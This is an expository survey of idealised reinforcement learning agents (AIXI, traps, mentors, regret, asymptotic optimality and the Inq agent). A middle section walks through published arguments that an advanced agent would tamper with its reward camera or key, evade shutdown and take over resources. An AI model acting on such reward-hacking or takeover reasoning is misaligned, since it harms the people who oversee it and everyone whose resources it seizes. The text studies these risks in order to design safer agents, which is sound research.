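# Conservative goal pursuit in idealised reinforcement learning agents

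## The idealised agent and its beliefs about the world

A reinforcement learning agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as it can over time. Research on conservative goal pursuit looks for ways to make such an agent cautious in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Much of this work is mathematical and deals with agents that nobody could build, which have unlimited computing power and begin with very general beliefs about what their world might be like. If one of these agents does something disastrous, the cause must be what it is trying to do or what it has had the chance to learn, since its computation is neither slow nor approximate.

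Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the difficulty that nobody can define every bad outcome in a complicated enough world. With such a definition, designers could program an agent to avoid them all. They add that getting an agent to pursue its goal cautiously is a problem even with arbitrary computing power. They and others study this problem in a setting that goes back to Marcus Hutter's theory of universal artificial intelligence, which he began to publish in 2000.

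### One unbroken life

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions drive its motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. The agent's history, written h, is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. The agent never restarts, so it has a single history that grows with each step.

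Reinforcement learning textbooks usually assume a simpler setting, the Markov decision process, in which the latest observation, called the "state", contains everything relevant to what happens next. Leike notes that most Atari video games fit this description if the last four frames of the screen are combined into a single observation. An agent in such a setting can return to the same state many times and learn by trial what each action does there.

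A weak agent in a simple world of this sort can be cautious by watching a trusted person and, in each state, taking only actions that the person has already taken in it. Cohen and Hutter explain why this fails in other environments. In a complex environment, the exact same state hardly ever recurs, and if the environment changes over time, an action that was safe from some state last month may not be safe from it today.

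The idealised agent works with whole histories. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) describes its state space as "the space of complete histories". This allows for the possibility that anything in the past can bear on the future. But each history is longer than the one before, so the agent is never in the same situation twice. It can apply past experience to the present only through its hypotheses about how the world works.

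### Policies, world-models and value

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after any history. A world-model, written ν, is a hypothesis about the environment that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. Any rule that gives these probabilities is a world-model, including the true environment, written μ. A policy and a world-model together fix the probability of every possible future, which is found by multiplying the probability of each action by the probability of the observation and reward that follow it, step by step.

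To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole future. The usual choice adds up the rewards but counts later ones for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of policy π in world-model ν after history h is

V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) · E( rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … ),

where E stands for the average over all futures, each weighted by the probability that π and ν give it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the sum inside the brackets can be at most 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front brings the value into the range from 0 to 1.

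When γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step has value 1, while a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards has value 0.01. The first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight. The technical reason for discounting is to keep an infinite sum finite, but it also determines how much a distant disaster counts. Losing all reward from 2,000 steps ahead onwards lowers today's value by at most about two billionths.

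The agents studied here do not know μ. An agent that did would only have to calculate which policy has the highest value in μ.

### Beliefs over a class of models

The agent has a model class, which is a countable set of world-models, and gives each world-model ν a prior weight w(ν) > 0, with the weights summing to 1. The set must be countable because uncountably many positive weights cannot sum to 1.

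After each step, the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the observation and reward that occurred, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The result is the posterior weight, w(ν | h). For example, if two models start with weight 0.5 each, and one assigned probability 0.9 to what happened while the other assigned 0.3, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A model that assigned probability 0 to something that happened drops to weight 0 and stays there. The agent's own actions don't count as evidence about a world-model, because world-models don't predict actions.

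All this helps only if the class contains the true environment μ. Realizability is the assumption that it does, and that the agent gave μ positive weight at the start. Leike argues that this assumption is weak when the class is as large as the set of all computable environments, because current physical theories are computable and nothing suggests that the universe is not. The assumption can still fail, and one reason is that the agent's own computations may be part of the world it is modelling.

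The standard way to set the prior weights, due to Ray Solomonoff, is to treat each world-model as a computer program and give shorter programs more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces ν, and the prior weight of ν is proportional to 2 to the power −K(ν). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a model that needs 1,010 bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a model that needs 1,000. Leike connects this scheme with Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data.

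"Shortest program" depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs the programs. Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter, so theorists often call the choice irrelevant in the limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the choice may matter in practice. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 100-bit interpreter can change the weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. An agent that acts on its beliefs from the first step could therefore behave very differently under different languages, and Leike proves that some choices make the agent misbehave drastically.

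### AIXI, and what the idealisation leaves alone

AIXI is the agent that holds these beliefs and maximises expected reward under them. Hutter builds it by taking the formula for the best policy in a known environment and putting in place of the unknown μ a mixture, written ξ, of all the models in the class. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, which covers all the computable ones. The value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate models:

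V(π, ξ, h) = the sum over all ν of w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h).

After every history, AIXI follows a policy that maximises this average. Its reliance on the average is a large part of why people worry about such agents. A plan might have value 0.9 in models that hold 99 per cent of the posterior weight, and value 0 in the models that hold the remaining 1 per cent, where it ends in ruin. The plan's average is 0.891, so AIXI will choose it over an alternative worth 0.85 in every model, because it treats a small chance of ruin like any other small loss.

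AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets more expected reward on average over the whole class of environments, weighted by the program prior. Genewein and colleagues point out that another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

AIXI is idealised in that the theory sets no limit on its computation. It weighs infinitely many programs and plans through every possible future, so no computer can run it. Hutter describes a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which he proves superior to any other agent with computation time t and program length l, but its own computation time grows as t · 2ˡ. For programs of only 100 bits, the factor 2ˡ already exceeds 10³⁰. Leike shows that no program can converge on AIXI's exact choices, however long it computes, although a program can converge on those of an agent whose value is within any chosen positive margin of AIXI's. The theory also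 assumes that the agent is outside its world, affecting it only through actions and affected by it only through observations and rewards, which fits a chess program better than a robot that can be switched off.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, argue that AIXI is a reasonable mathematical stand-in for advanced AI because it idealises the bias towards simplicity that large neural networks show. The analogy is loose, and it is more informative about problems that persist even with unlimited computation than about solutions that require unlimited computation.

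The agent has only its prior and its history to go on, so its information is not idealised. It cannot find out what an action does in the true environment without taking it. Hutter remarks that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define. A more important difference for safety is that the rules of chess are known in advance, so an agent can work out the result of a terrible move without playing it.

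Leike states that, given realizability, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value. There is no such guarantee for policies it does not follow, so the agent can stay wrong indefinitely about something it has never tried.

### Traps, mentors and regret

Being wrong about an untried action is most serious when the action leads into a trap, a situation that permanently closes off good outcomes, as when a robot drives off a quay. The agent may not notice at the time, since rewards can stay high for a while after the decisive action. Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means that every policy leads from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so the agent can recover from any action. The general setting does not assume this, and an agent in it cannot guarantee its own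 safety without outside help.

The help usually comes from a mentor, which is a human or a trusted policy that can choose actions for the agent. A query is a request for the mentor to choose or show the action for the current step. The mentor has to know some safe action but does not have to recognise every catastrophic one, as Ebtekar and Cohen stress for their own agent. For example, a person can reliably stay out of a chemical plant's control room without being able to say which sequences of valve settings would blow up the plant.

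Some agents also keep a set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy and update this set only on steps where the mentor acts. For these agents, realizability also requires the set to contain the mentor's true policy.

Regret measures how much less reward an agent gets than some benchmark policy, and it depends heavily on when the comparison starts. Suppose an agent could collect a reward of 1 at every step, but after doing so ten times it falls into a trap where the reward is always 0. After 1,000 steps, its regret is 990 compared with a policy that avoided the trap from the beginning. But its regret from the moment it entered the trap is 0 compared with the best policy available from there, because no policy can earn any reward inside the trap. A theorem that guarantees small regret of this second kind therefore doesn't rule out falling into a trap. A guarantee of small regret against the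 best policy from the start would be much more useful, but Leike points out that, because of traps, no agent can ensure in general environments that this regret grows more slowly than time.

### A floor under the weight of the truth

Several safety proofs for cautious agents need a guarantee that misleading evidence, which can come early, is unlikely to make the agent all but rule out the true environment. An agent that did so would give little weight to the dangers of that environment. The guarantee is that if the true environment has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior weight stays above δw throughout the agent's life.

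The proof tracks the inverse of the weight on the truth, which rises when the truth becomes less credible to the agent. Let e be the next observation and reward, μ(e) its true probability, and ξ(e) the probability the agent's mixture gives it. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on the truth by μ(e)/ξ(e), so it multiplies the inverse weight by ξ(e)/μ(e). Since e occurs with probability μ(e), the average multiplier for the inverse weight is the sum of μ(e) · ξ(e)/μ(e) over all e. This simplifies to the sum of ξ(e), which is 1.

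For example, suppose a lamp's true chance of lighting is 0.5, but the mixture assigns it 0.6. If the lamp lights, the inverse weight is multiplied by 1.2. If it stays dark, the inverse weight is multiplied by 0.8. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the factors average to 1.

The inverse weight of the truth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, as in a fair game. It is also never negative, and a martingale that is never negative seldom grows very large. Cohen and Hutter explain why with a bet. Let w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so that the inverse weight starts at 100. Somebody buys a share at that price and plans to sell if it ever reaches 2,000. Because the game is fair, the expected proceeds cannot exceed 100, so the chance of a sale is at most 100/2,000, or 0.05. With probability at least 0.95, the inverse weight therefore stays below 2,000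 forever, and the weight of the truth stays above 1/2,000 = 0.0005.

The argument holds for any policy, because the average multiplier is 1 whichever action the agent takes. The same bound holds if an observation that other models allow has zero probability under the true model. That observation never occurs, so the average multiplier drops below 1 and the inverse weight is a supermartingale, which on average stays level or falls. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the result in this form.

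Despite the floor, the agent may never identify the truth. Bengio and colleagues show that the weight of the truth tends to 1 when the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This need not hold for a single history shaped by the agent's own choices, because a false model that differs from the truth only about actions the agent never takes will keep its share of the weight indefinitely.

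The floor depends heavily on w. If the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits, the program prior gives it a weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For δ = 0.05, the floor is a twentieth of that, which is positive but too small to be useful in practice. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long initial period and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If the true environment has reached a weight of 0.5 by then, the floor is 0.025, and an agent that considers every model above the floor considers at most 40.

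## Why unlimited computation does not make the agent safe

We can test Cohen and Hutter's claim that making an agent cautious stays hard even with arbitrary computing power by imagining that the designers have an unlimited computer and asking what they still cannot get it to do.

### What computation does solve

Leike distinguishes planning, where the agent knows the true environment and looks for the best policy in it, from reinforcement learning, where the agent must also learn what the environment is. Planning is difficult only because real computers are limited, so unlimited computation would solve it.

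Chess is the standard example. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a program could play perfect chess by searching the tree of all legal moves. The tree is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, as the Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* points out. An unlimited computer could search the whole tree before its first move.

Unlimited computation also makes Bayesian inference exact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrates this with an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it, scores the answers and then starts again with a new picture. A program with enough computing power could treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box and discard those that are inconsistent with the scores so far. It would then weight the remaining hypotheses by simplicity and give the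 answers with the highest predicted score. It would become very good at answering questions about pictures, although nobody had told it anything about vision.

The box has two convenient features that the real world lacks. No mistake is final, because a wrong answer loses some points and another question follows, and no action can break the box open. MIRI explains that the program takes no account of how a hypothesis produces the score, so if the box could be broken open, the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to open it and alter it to give top marks forever.

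### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent gets no second chance. The agent has two actions, a and b. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which.

Let the high reward be 1 and the low reward 0. Action a leads to Heaven in world X, and action b does in world Y. The agent observes the same things in both worlds before it chooses, and nothing it does afterwards affects the outcome. The only feature of a policy that affects its value is therefore p, the probability of choosing a. The policy's value is p in X and 1 − p in Y.

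A policy's values in X and Y add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or lower, however much computation the agent has. A policy that always chooses a gets 1 in X and 0 in Y. A policy that flips a fair coin gets 1/2 in both, which means it sends the agent to Hell half the time.

After T steps, the agent's expected regret against the best policy for each world is (1 − p)T in X and pT in Y. In at least one of them, it therefore loses an average of at least 1/2 per step, however long it runs. X and Y can each be described in a few lines of code, so both belong to the class of all computable environments, and no agent can guarantee that its regret will grow more slowly than T in every environment in that class.

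A Bayesian agent will still choose, based on its prior. If it gives X a weight of 0.9, it chooses a and expects a value of 0.9. If the true world is Y, the first reward of 0 moves all its weight to Y, but it has already chosen a and the correction comes too late. Its inference was exact, but it had no evidence when it chose, so it could only rely on its prior. A prior can also make an agent too cautious. If an agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that raising its left arm leads to Hell, it will never raise the arm and so never collect the evidence that would refute the hypothesis.

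Now suppose the agent can also stay put, for a reward of 0.5 per step, and that it learns nothing by waiting. It can then avoid Hell for certain. But waiting forever gives a regret of T/2 in both worlds, and no mixture of waiting and choosing has a lower regret in the worse of the two. So an agent that knows a safe action can stay safe, but only by giving up any guarantee of nearly the best possible reward. This is a good reason to compare a cautious agent with its mentor instead of with the best possible policy, as Plaut and colleagues do.

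### Ways out, and what they cost

There are still ways for an agent to learn, which Plaut and colleagues group by their assumptions. The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from any error, for example because it is occasionally reset to its starting position or because every state can be reached from every other. Other researchers give the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact rule for which actions cause catastrophe, or a fully safe policy combined with periodic resets. A smaller group lets the agent ask a mentor.

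With assumptions like these, much of the problem becomes one of statistics and engineering. Leike cites a bound for ergodic Markov decision processes in which regret after t steps is at most proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to d · S · √(A · t). Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and d the number of steps a policy needs on average to get from one state to any other. If the agent runs a hundred times longer, the bound on its total regret grows tenfold, so the bound on its average regret per step falls to a tenth. No policy leads out of a trap, so if the environment contains one, d is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

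Leike also proves that in more general environments, an agent using Thompson sampling has regret that grows more slowly than time, provided the environment lets it recover from mistakes. Such an agent draws one world-model at random from its posterior and follows the best policy for that model for a while.

The world meets such conditions fairly often for a robot arm in a cage with a technician beside it. The world is also safer than the Heaven or Hell problem because physical laws are the same everywhere and the effects of most local actions fade with distance. The results of nearby actions are therefore some evidence about actions not yet tried. The first people to experiment with electricity could not have proved that their apparatus would leave the world intact, but it did.

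Plaut and colleagues reply that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in use that it was not prepared for in the laboratory, and that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. The agent also needs a source for its prior knowledge, as Cohen and Hutter point out about planning methods that guard against small errors in the agent's model of its environment. Those methods require the agent to know the approximate probability of every transition, including transitions into failure. To learn those probabilities by experience, it would have to visit every failure state that the method is supposed to avoid.

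So the optimists are right about a large range of machines. The disagreement is about whether a very general agent would stay within that range.

### Writing down what to avoid

If the agent cannot safely discover which outcomes are terrible, its designers might try to give it a list. Computation does not help them write that list, because a powerful enough search process finds routes to its goal that they never considered. MIRI gives an example from 2002, when the researchers Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillating circuit. One of its solutions did without the capacitors that a human engineer would have used, and instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Simulating a board with every feature the designers thought relevant would not have revealed this solution, because radio reception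 was not among those features.

Even a goal that can be stated in one sentence is hard to specify to an agent. MIRI imagines a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. A brute-force learner would find programs that predict its sensory input very well. But it has no way to look inside such a program and count the carbon atoms, and the best program may change completely when the learner discovers that atoms have parts. A list of forbidden outcomes has the same problem, because forbidding explosions requires defining what counts as an explosion inside an arbitrary program.

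Reward avoids the difficulty because every world-model predicts it as a number, so the agent need not look inside the model. But the number only stands in for what the designers want. An alternative is to give the agent an instruction in English. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen asks where in the program the words "make the world better" would go, and how they would affect the choice of actions. He doesn't think it impossible to build a program that follows text as intended, but he had seen no convincing proposal. Language models now act on written instructions, but they learned to do so partly from ratings of their answers, which are also a reward signal.

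### Two explanations of the same rewards

Suppose the designers choose the reward perfectly, so that operators watch the agent's work and press a key exactly when they are satisfied. One world-model ties reward to the operators' satisfaction and another ties it to the key. Both models assign the same probability to every past reward, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor at each step and the ratio between them never changes. Under the program prior, that ratio depends on the lengths of the models' programs. If satisfaction takes 20 more bits to describe than the key, the satisfaction model starts with about a millionth of the key model's weight and still has that fraction after a billion steps.

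Unlike in the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can get evidence here without ruining itself. The key only has to be pressed once while the operators are unhappy. The reward would still arrive, because the computer registers the key, and the agent would learn that its reward depends on the key rather than on the operators' happiness. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, observe that the key hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some policy would then let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI would find that policy and follow it. More accurate inference makes this outcome more likely.

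Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne developed the point into a longer argument in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen and Hutter summarised it in an essay that The Decoder republished. They imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 measuring how good the world is. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The argument relies on six assumptions to conclude that this ambiguity leads to disaster.

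The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games and has to spend the first few working out what each game rewards. AIXI meets this assumption by construction, but trained neural networks may not. In the best-known case against the assumption, the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward is not, in general, what reinforcement learning agents optimise. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it earned, without building a world-model. Reward shapes such a policy during training, but the finished policy need not aim at it. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but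 few people make that their goal.

Cohen answers both points. An agent that must discover its task as it goes has to treat some observation as evidence about its goal, whatever that observation is called, and it can interfere with that observation. Evolution is slow and works only through real lives, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a world-model can also test a policy on imagined situations, so it could prepare the policy for the equivalent of sperm banks before the policy encounters it.

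*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) has since proved that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. The result supports Cohen's claim about model-building, even for agents trained without an explicit model. It does not show whether the model covers the mechanism that produces the reward, or whether the agent aims at reward at all.

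The next assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Testing two hypotheses is a waste of time if one is a billion times more likely than the other and only five more rewards count, but an easy test is worth doing if they are comparably likely and the agent has a long life ahead. Cohen accepts that an agent need not plan this way. He says he designed a pessimistic agent that instead plans for the worst plausible world.

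The argument depends heavily on the third assumption, that the agent does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis. The assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about planet Earth and a computer there that scores chess games. But an agent that has to understand cameras and computers to do its work already models most of what the camera hypothesis involves, so the hypothesis adds little complexity.

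One of the podcast's hosts suggested fixing this by putting false numbers in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as void, say by pressing a button. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. This hypothesis fits just as well and is only slightly more complicated. He allowed that many such measures together might add enough complexity to matter, and said he would like to see people try.

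Fourth, the agent must lose little reward by experimenting. In the example, it slips a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. Whether the loss is small depends on how far ahead the agent looks, because a test takes up a larger share of a short future. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave as the article predicts.

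The last two assumptions are that some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent at any game that can be won. Cohen argues that controlling only the camera would be a poor plan for long-term reward, because people would switch off an agent they caught tampering. Even a secure agent could use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or cosmic rays. It will do so if this cuts the chance of failing to get a million years of maximal reward from one in a million to one in ten million. Nothing in its objective penalises using that energy, some of which people need to grow food.

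An agent whose discount factor γ is very close to 1 has a good deal to gain from guarding a camera for a million years. With γ = 0.99 and steps of one second, it has almost nothing to gain, because rewards more than half an hour away barely count.

Cohen doubts that other powerful agents would keep this one in check, because they too would intervene in their own rewards if they could, and one very advanced agent could offer them all maximal reward for standing aside. Cohen also thinks that giving two agents opposite goals would be unstable, like having two people shoot basketballs at one hoop from opposite sides and relying on the balls to collide every time.

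The argument depends on a series of judgments about what advanced agents would be like, and only parts of it have been proved. Most of these judgments look sound for AIXI with a long horizon and a rich set of actions. Researchers could try to design other agents for which at least one of them is false, and Cohen and Hutter ask them to do so. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal diagrams to study when an agent has an instrumental reason to tamper with its reward process. They find that some changes to the objective remove the incentive to tamper with the reward function. So the danger comes from combining great ability with a particular objective, and designers have some choice about the objective.

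### Is it worth studying agents that nobody can build?

MIRI starts by assuming unlimited computing power because it picks research problems by asking what we would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Its favourite example is Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden in it. Poe was right about the Turk, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the one before. He lacked the idea of searching a tree of moves. After Shannon supplied it, computers still took until 1997 to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but programmers knew what they were trying to approximate.

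*Unbounded analysis* concludes that someone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less. It calls AIXI a watershed because AIXI was the first complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power, which let people point out exactly how its goals differ from its designers'.

The article also describes how the method can go wrong. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a crash would have exposed go unnoticed. It is also easy to assume away the hard part of a problem. For example, to study an agent that designs its own successor, one could suppose that the agent simulates the successor exactly. The agent then has to be larger than its successor, so the model no longer addresses how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself.

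More broadly, critics doubt that useful AI systems approximate any one ideal algorithm. They see many approximations with different trade-offs, and think AIXI would be a bad way to use limited computing power. Deep learning has come a long way without a theory of the ideal agent. MIRI grants that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI, but defends the theory as a source of concepts, much as probability theory is useful to people who will never build a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

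Some results about idealised cautious agents apply to real systems more readily than others. The Heaven or Hell argument does not depend on computing power, so it applies to a small program or a person as much as to AIXI. The argument about reward relies on the agent searching for the plan with the most reward, so it applies to a trained network only to the extent that the network does something similar. Safety guarantees are the hardest to carry over, because their proofs use the exact posterior. Cohen and Hutter say they gave up tractability to get their guarantees, and they hope that workable approximations will preserve them. Cohen said on the Hear This Idea podcast that he was stuck on getting a pessimistic learner to run in practice, and that something in it was not working.

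## Why an agent that explores enough to become optimal is unsafe

An idealised agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it can stay wrong forever about actions it never tries. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is exploration, which means taking an action that doesn't look best in order to learn from it. But in a world with traps, the amount of exploration an agent needs to end up behaving optimally in every computable environment is enough to ruin it.

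### Optimality measured from the present

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two standards for an agent that starts out ignorant. Write V\*(μ, h) for the best value any policy can attain in the true environment μ after history h. A policy π falls short of this by the gap

V\*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h).

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap shrinks to 0 with probability 1 as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far shrinks to 0. The weak standard allows an agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of steps on which they happen shrinks to 0. For example, an agent with a large gap at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and no gap at other steps, meets the weak standard but not the strong one.

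Both standards measure the gap from the agent's current history, wherever its past actions have led. If the agent is in a trap that gives 0 reward forever, the gap is 0, as is regret counted from the moment it entered the trap, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out themselves, and thought it unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps.

### Exploring forever, but less and less

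Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring. Action a always gives a reward of 0.5. Action b gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9. It assigns a weight of 0.5 to the hypothesis that b's reward stays at 0 forever, and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with less weight on later ones.

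At first, trying b once has an expected value of about 0.59, which is more than the 0.5 from a. But suppose the agent tries b at step 100 and gets 0. It now gives a weight of 102/103 to the hypothesis that b never gives any reward, so another try is worth at most about 0.46, and the agent sticks to a. If b starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will keep collecting half the reward it could have.

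No deterministic policy can meet the strong standard under any computable discount function. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with an environment where one action gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 0. For its value to approach the optimum there, a policy must eventually stop taking long runs of the zero-reward action. But in another environment, identical up to that point, a long enough run of the same action makes a reward of 1 permanently available. The policy never completes such a run, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.

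Random exploration can get around this proof. An agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t explores less and less often, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with probability 1 the agent explores infinitely many times.

Whether an agent can explore enough to become weakly optimal depends on how far ahead it looks. With geometric discounting, where γ is constant, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for deterministic computable environments. It explores in random bursts that slowly get longer. They also prove that no such agent exists if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). An agent with that discount function looks further ahead as it ages, and at step t half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t. To check everything that matters to it, the agent would need exploratory bursts as long as its life so far, which would take up too much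 of its time.

Later agents can handle environments that involve chance. Lattimore's BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold, is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap of a Thompson sampling agent shrinks to 0 without that condition on the horizon. The agent still fails the strong standard because it follows each sampled model for a whole stretch of time. A bad draw therefore leaves it with a large gap, and in some environments it keeps making bad draws forever.

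### Inq, an agent that explores to learn

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that an agent can meet the strong standard in all computable environments, including those with chance. Their agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. It measures learning by how much its posterior weights change. If the history h continues with a stretch h′, the information gain is

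IG(h′ | h) = the sum over all ν of w(ν | hh′) · log( w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h) ).

This is the KL divergence of the new weights from the old ones, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the weights of two models change from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25, the gain is about 0.19 bits. If the weights stay the same, the gain is 0.

Inq cannot know its gain in advance, but it can average over the outcomes it thinks possible. For every length m, it finds the m-step plan with the highest expected gain, which Cohen and colleagues call an expedition. At each step it follows a given expedition with probability

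min( 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected gain ),

where η is a constant. If it follows no expedition, it takes the action that looks best for reward. An expedition of length m can have started at the present step or at any of the m − 1 steps before it, so Inq has up to m of them to consider at once. The cap keeps their combined probability at or below 1/(m(m + 1)), and these limits add up to 1 over all lengths.

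Inq decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition. It chooses a ten-step expedition with probability at most 1/1,100 at each step, so the chance of choosing it ten times in a row is at most about 1 in 10³⁰. Exploring this way is extremely slow, but an agent that committed to finishing long expeditions would have a large gap each time it started one.

The proof of optimality relies on Inq having only a finite amount to learn, which holds because Cohen and colleagues choose a prior with finite entropy. Suppose the expected information gain from some expedition rose above a fixed level infinitely often. Inq would have a fixed chance of completing the expedition each time, so on average it would learn an infinite amount, which is impossible. Expected gains therefore fall to 0, and so does the probability of exploring.

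The weight of the true environment does not fall to 0, by the martingale argument described earlier. So once Inq expects to learn almost nothing from any m-step plan, its predictions for every m-step plan must be close to the truth. The last requirement is a bounded horizon, meaning that some fixed number of steps always accounts for nearly all the discount weight on future rewards, as it does under geometric discounting. Accurate predictions over that many steps are then enough to choose a nearly optimal policy. If the horizon keeps growing, it may extend beyond what Inq has learned to predict, and Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal.

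Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent, AIQI, that comes close to the strong standard without a world-model. It directly predicts its future reward for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random at a small constant rate. If discounting is geometric or faster and the class of predictors contains the true one, the gap between the agent's performance and optimal performance eventually stays within any margin the designer chooses.

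No computer could run an agent that meets even the weak standard in every computable environment. For any deterministic computable policy, a short program can simulate the policy and give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy takes, so the policy never receives any reward. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple change extends the argument to policies that use randomness.

### An agent that must try everything

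Cohen and colleagues then asked what such an agent does in a dangerous world. Their theorem is about events, where an event is any set of infinite histories, such as all those in which a certain valve opens at some point. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, and some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps from that situation, would cause the event with at least a fixed probability. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible, which means roughly that from some time on the agent can do nothing to bring it about.

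The theorem also needs the "No Heaven" assumption, that in the true environment the agent's value does not keep returning arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't receive nearly maximal reward for almost all of the future it cares about.

Given this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents: either the event happens, or the share of time in which it is accessible tends to zero.

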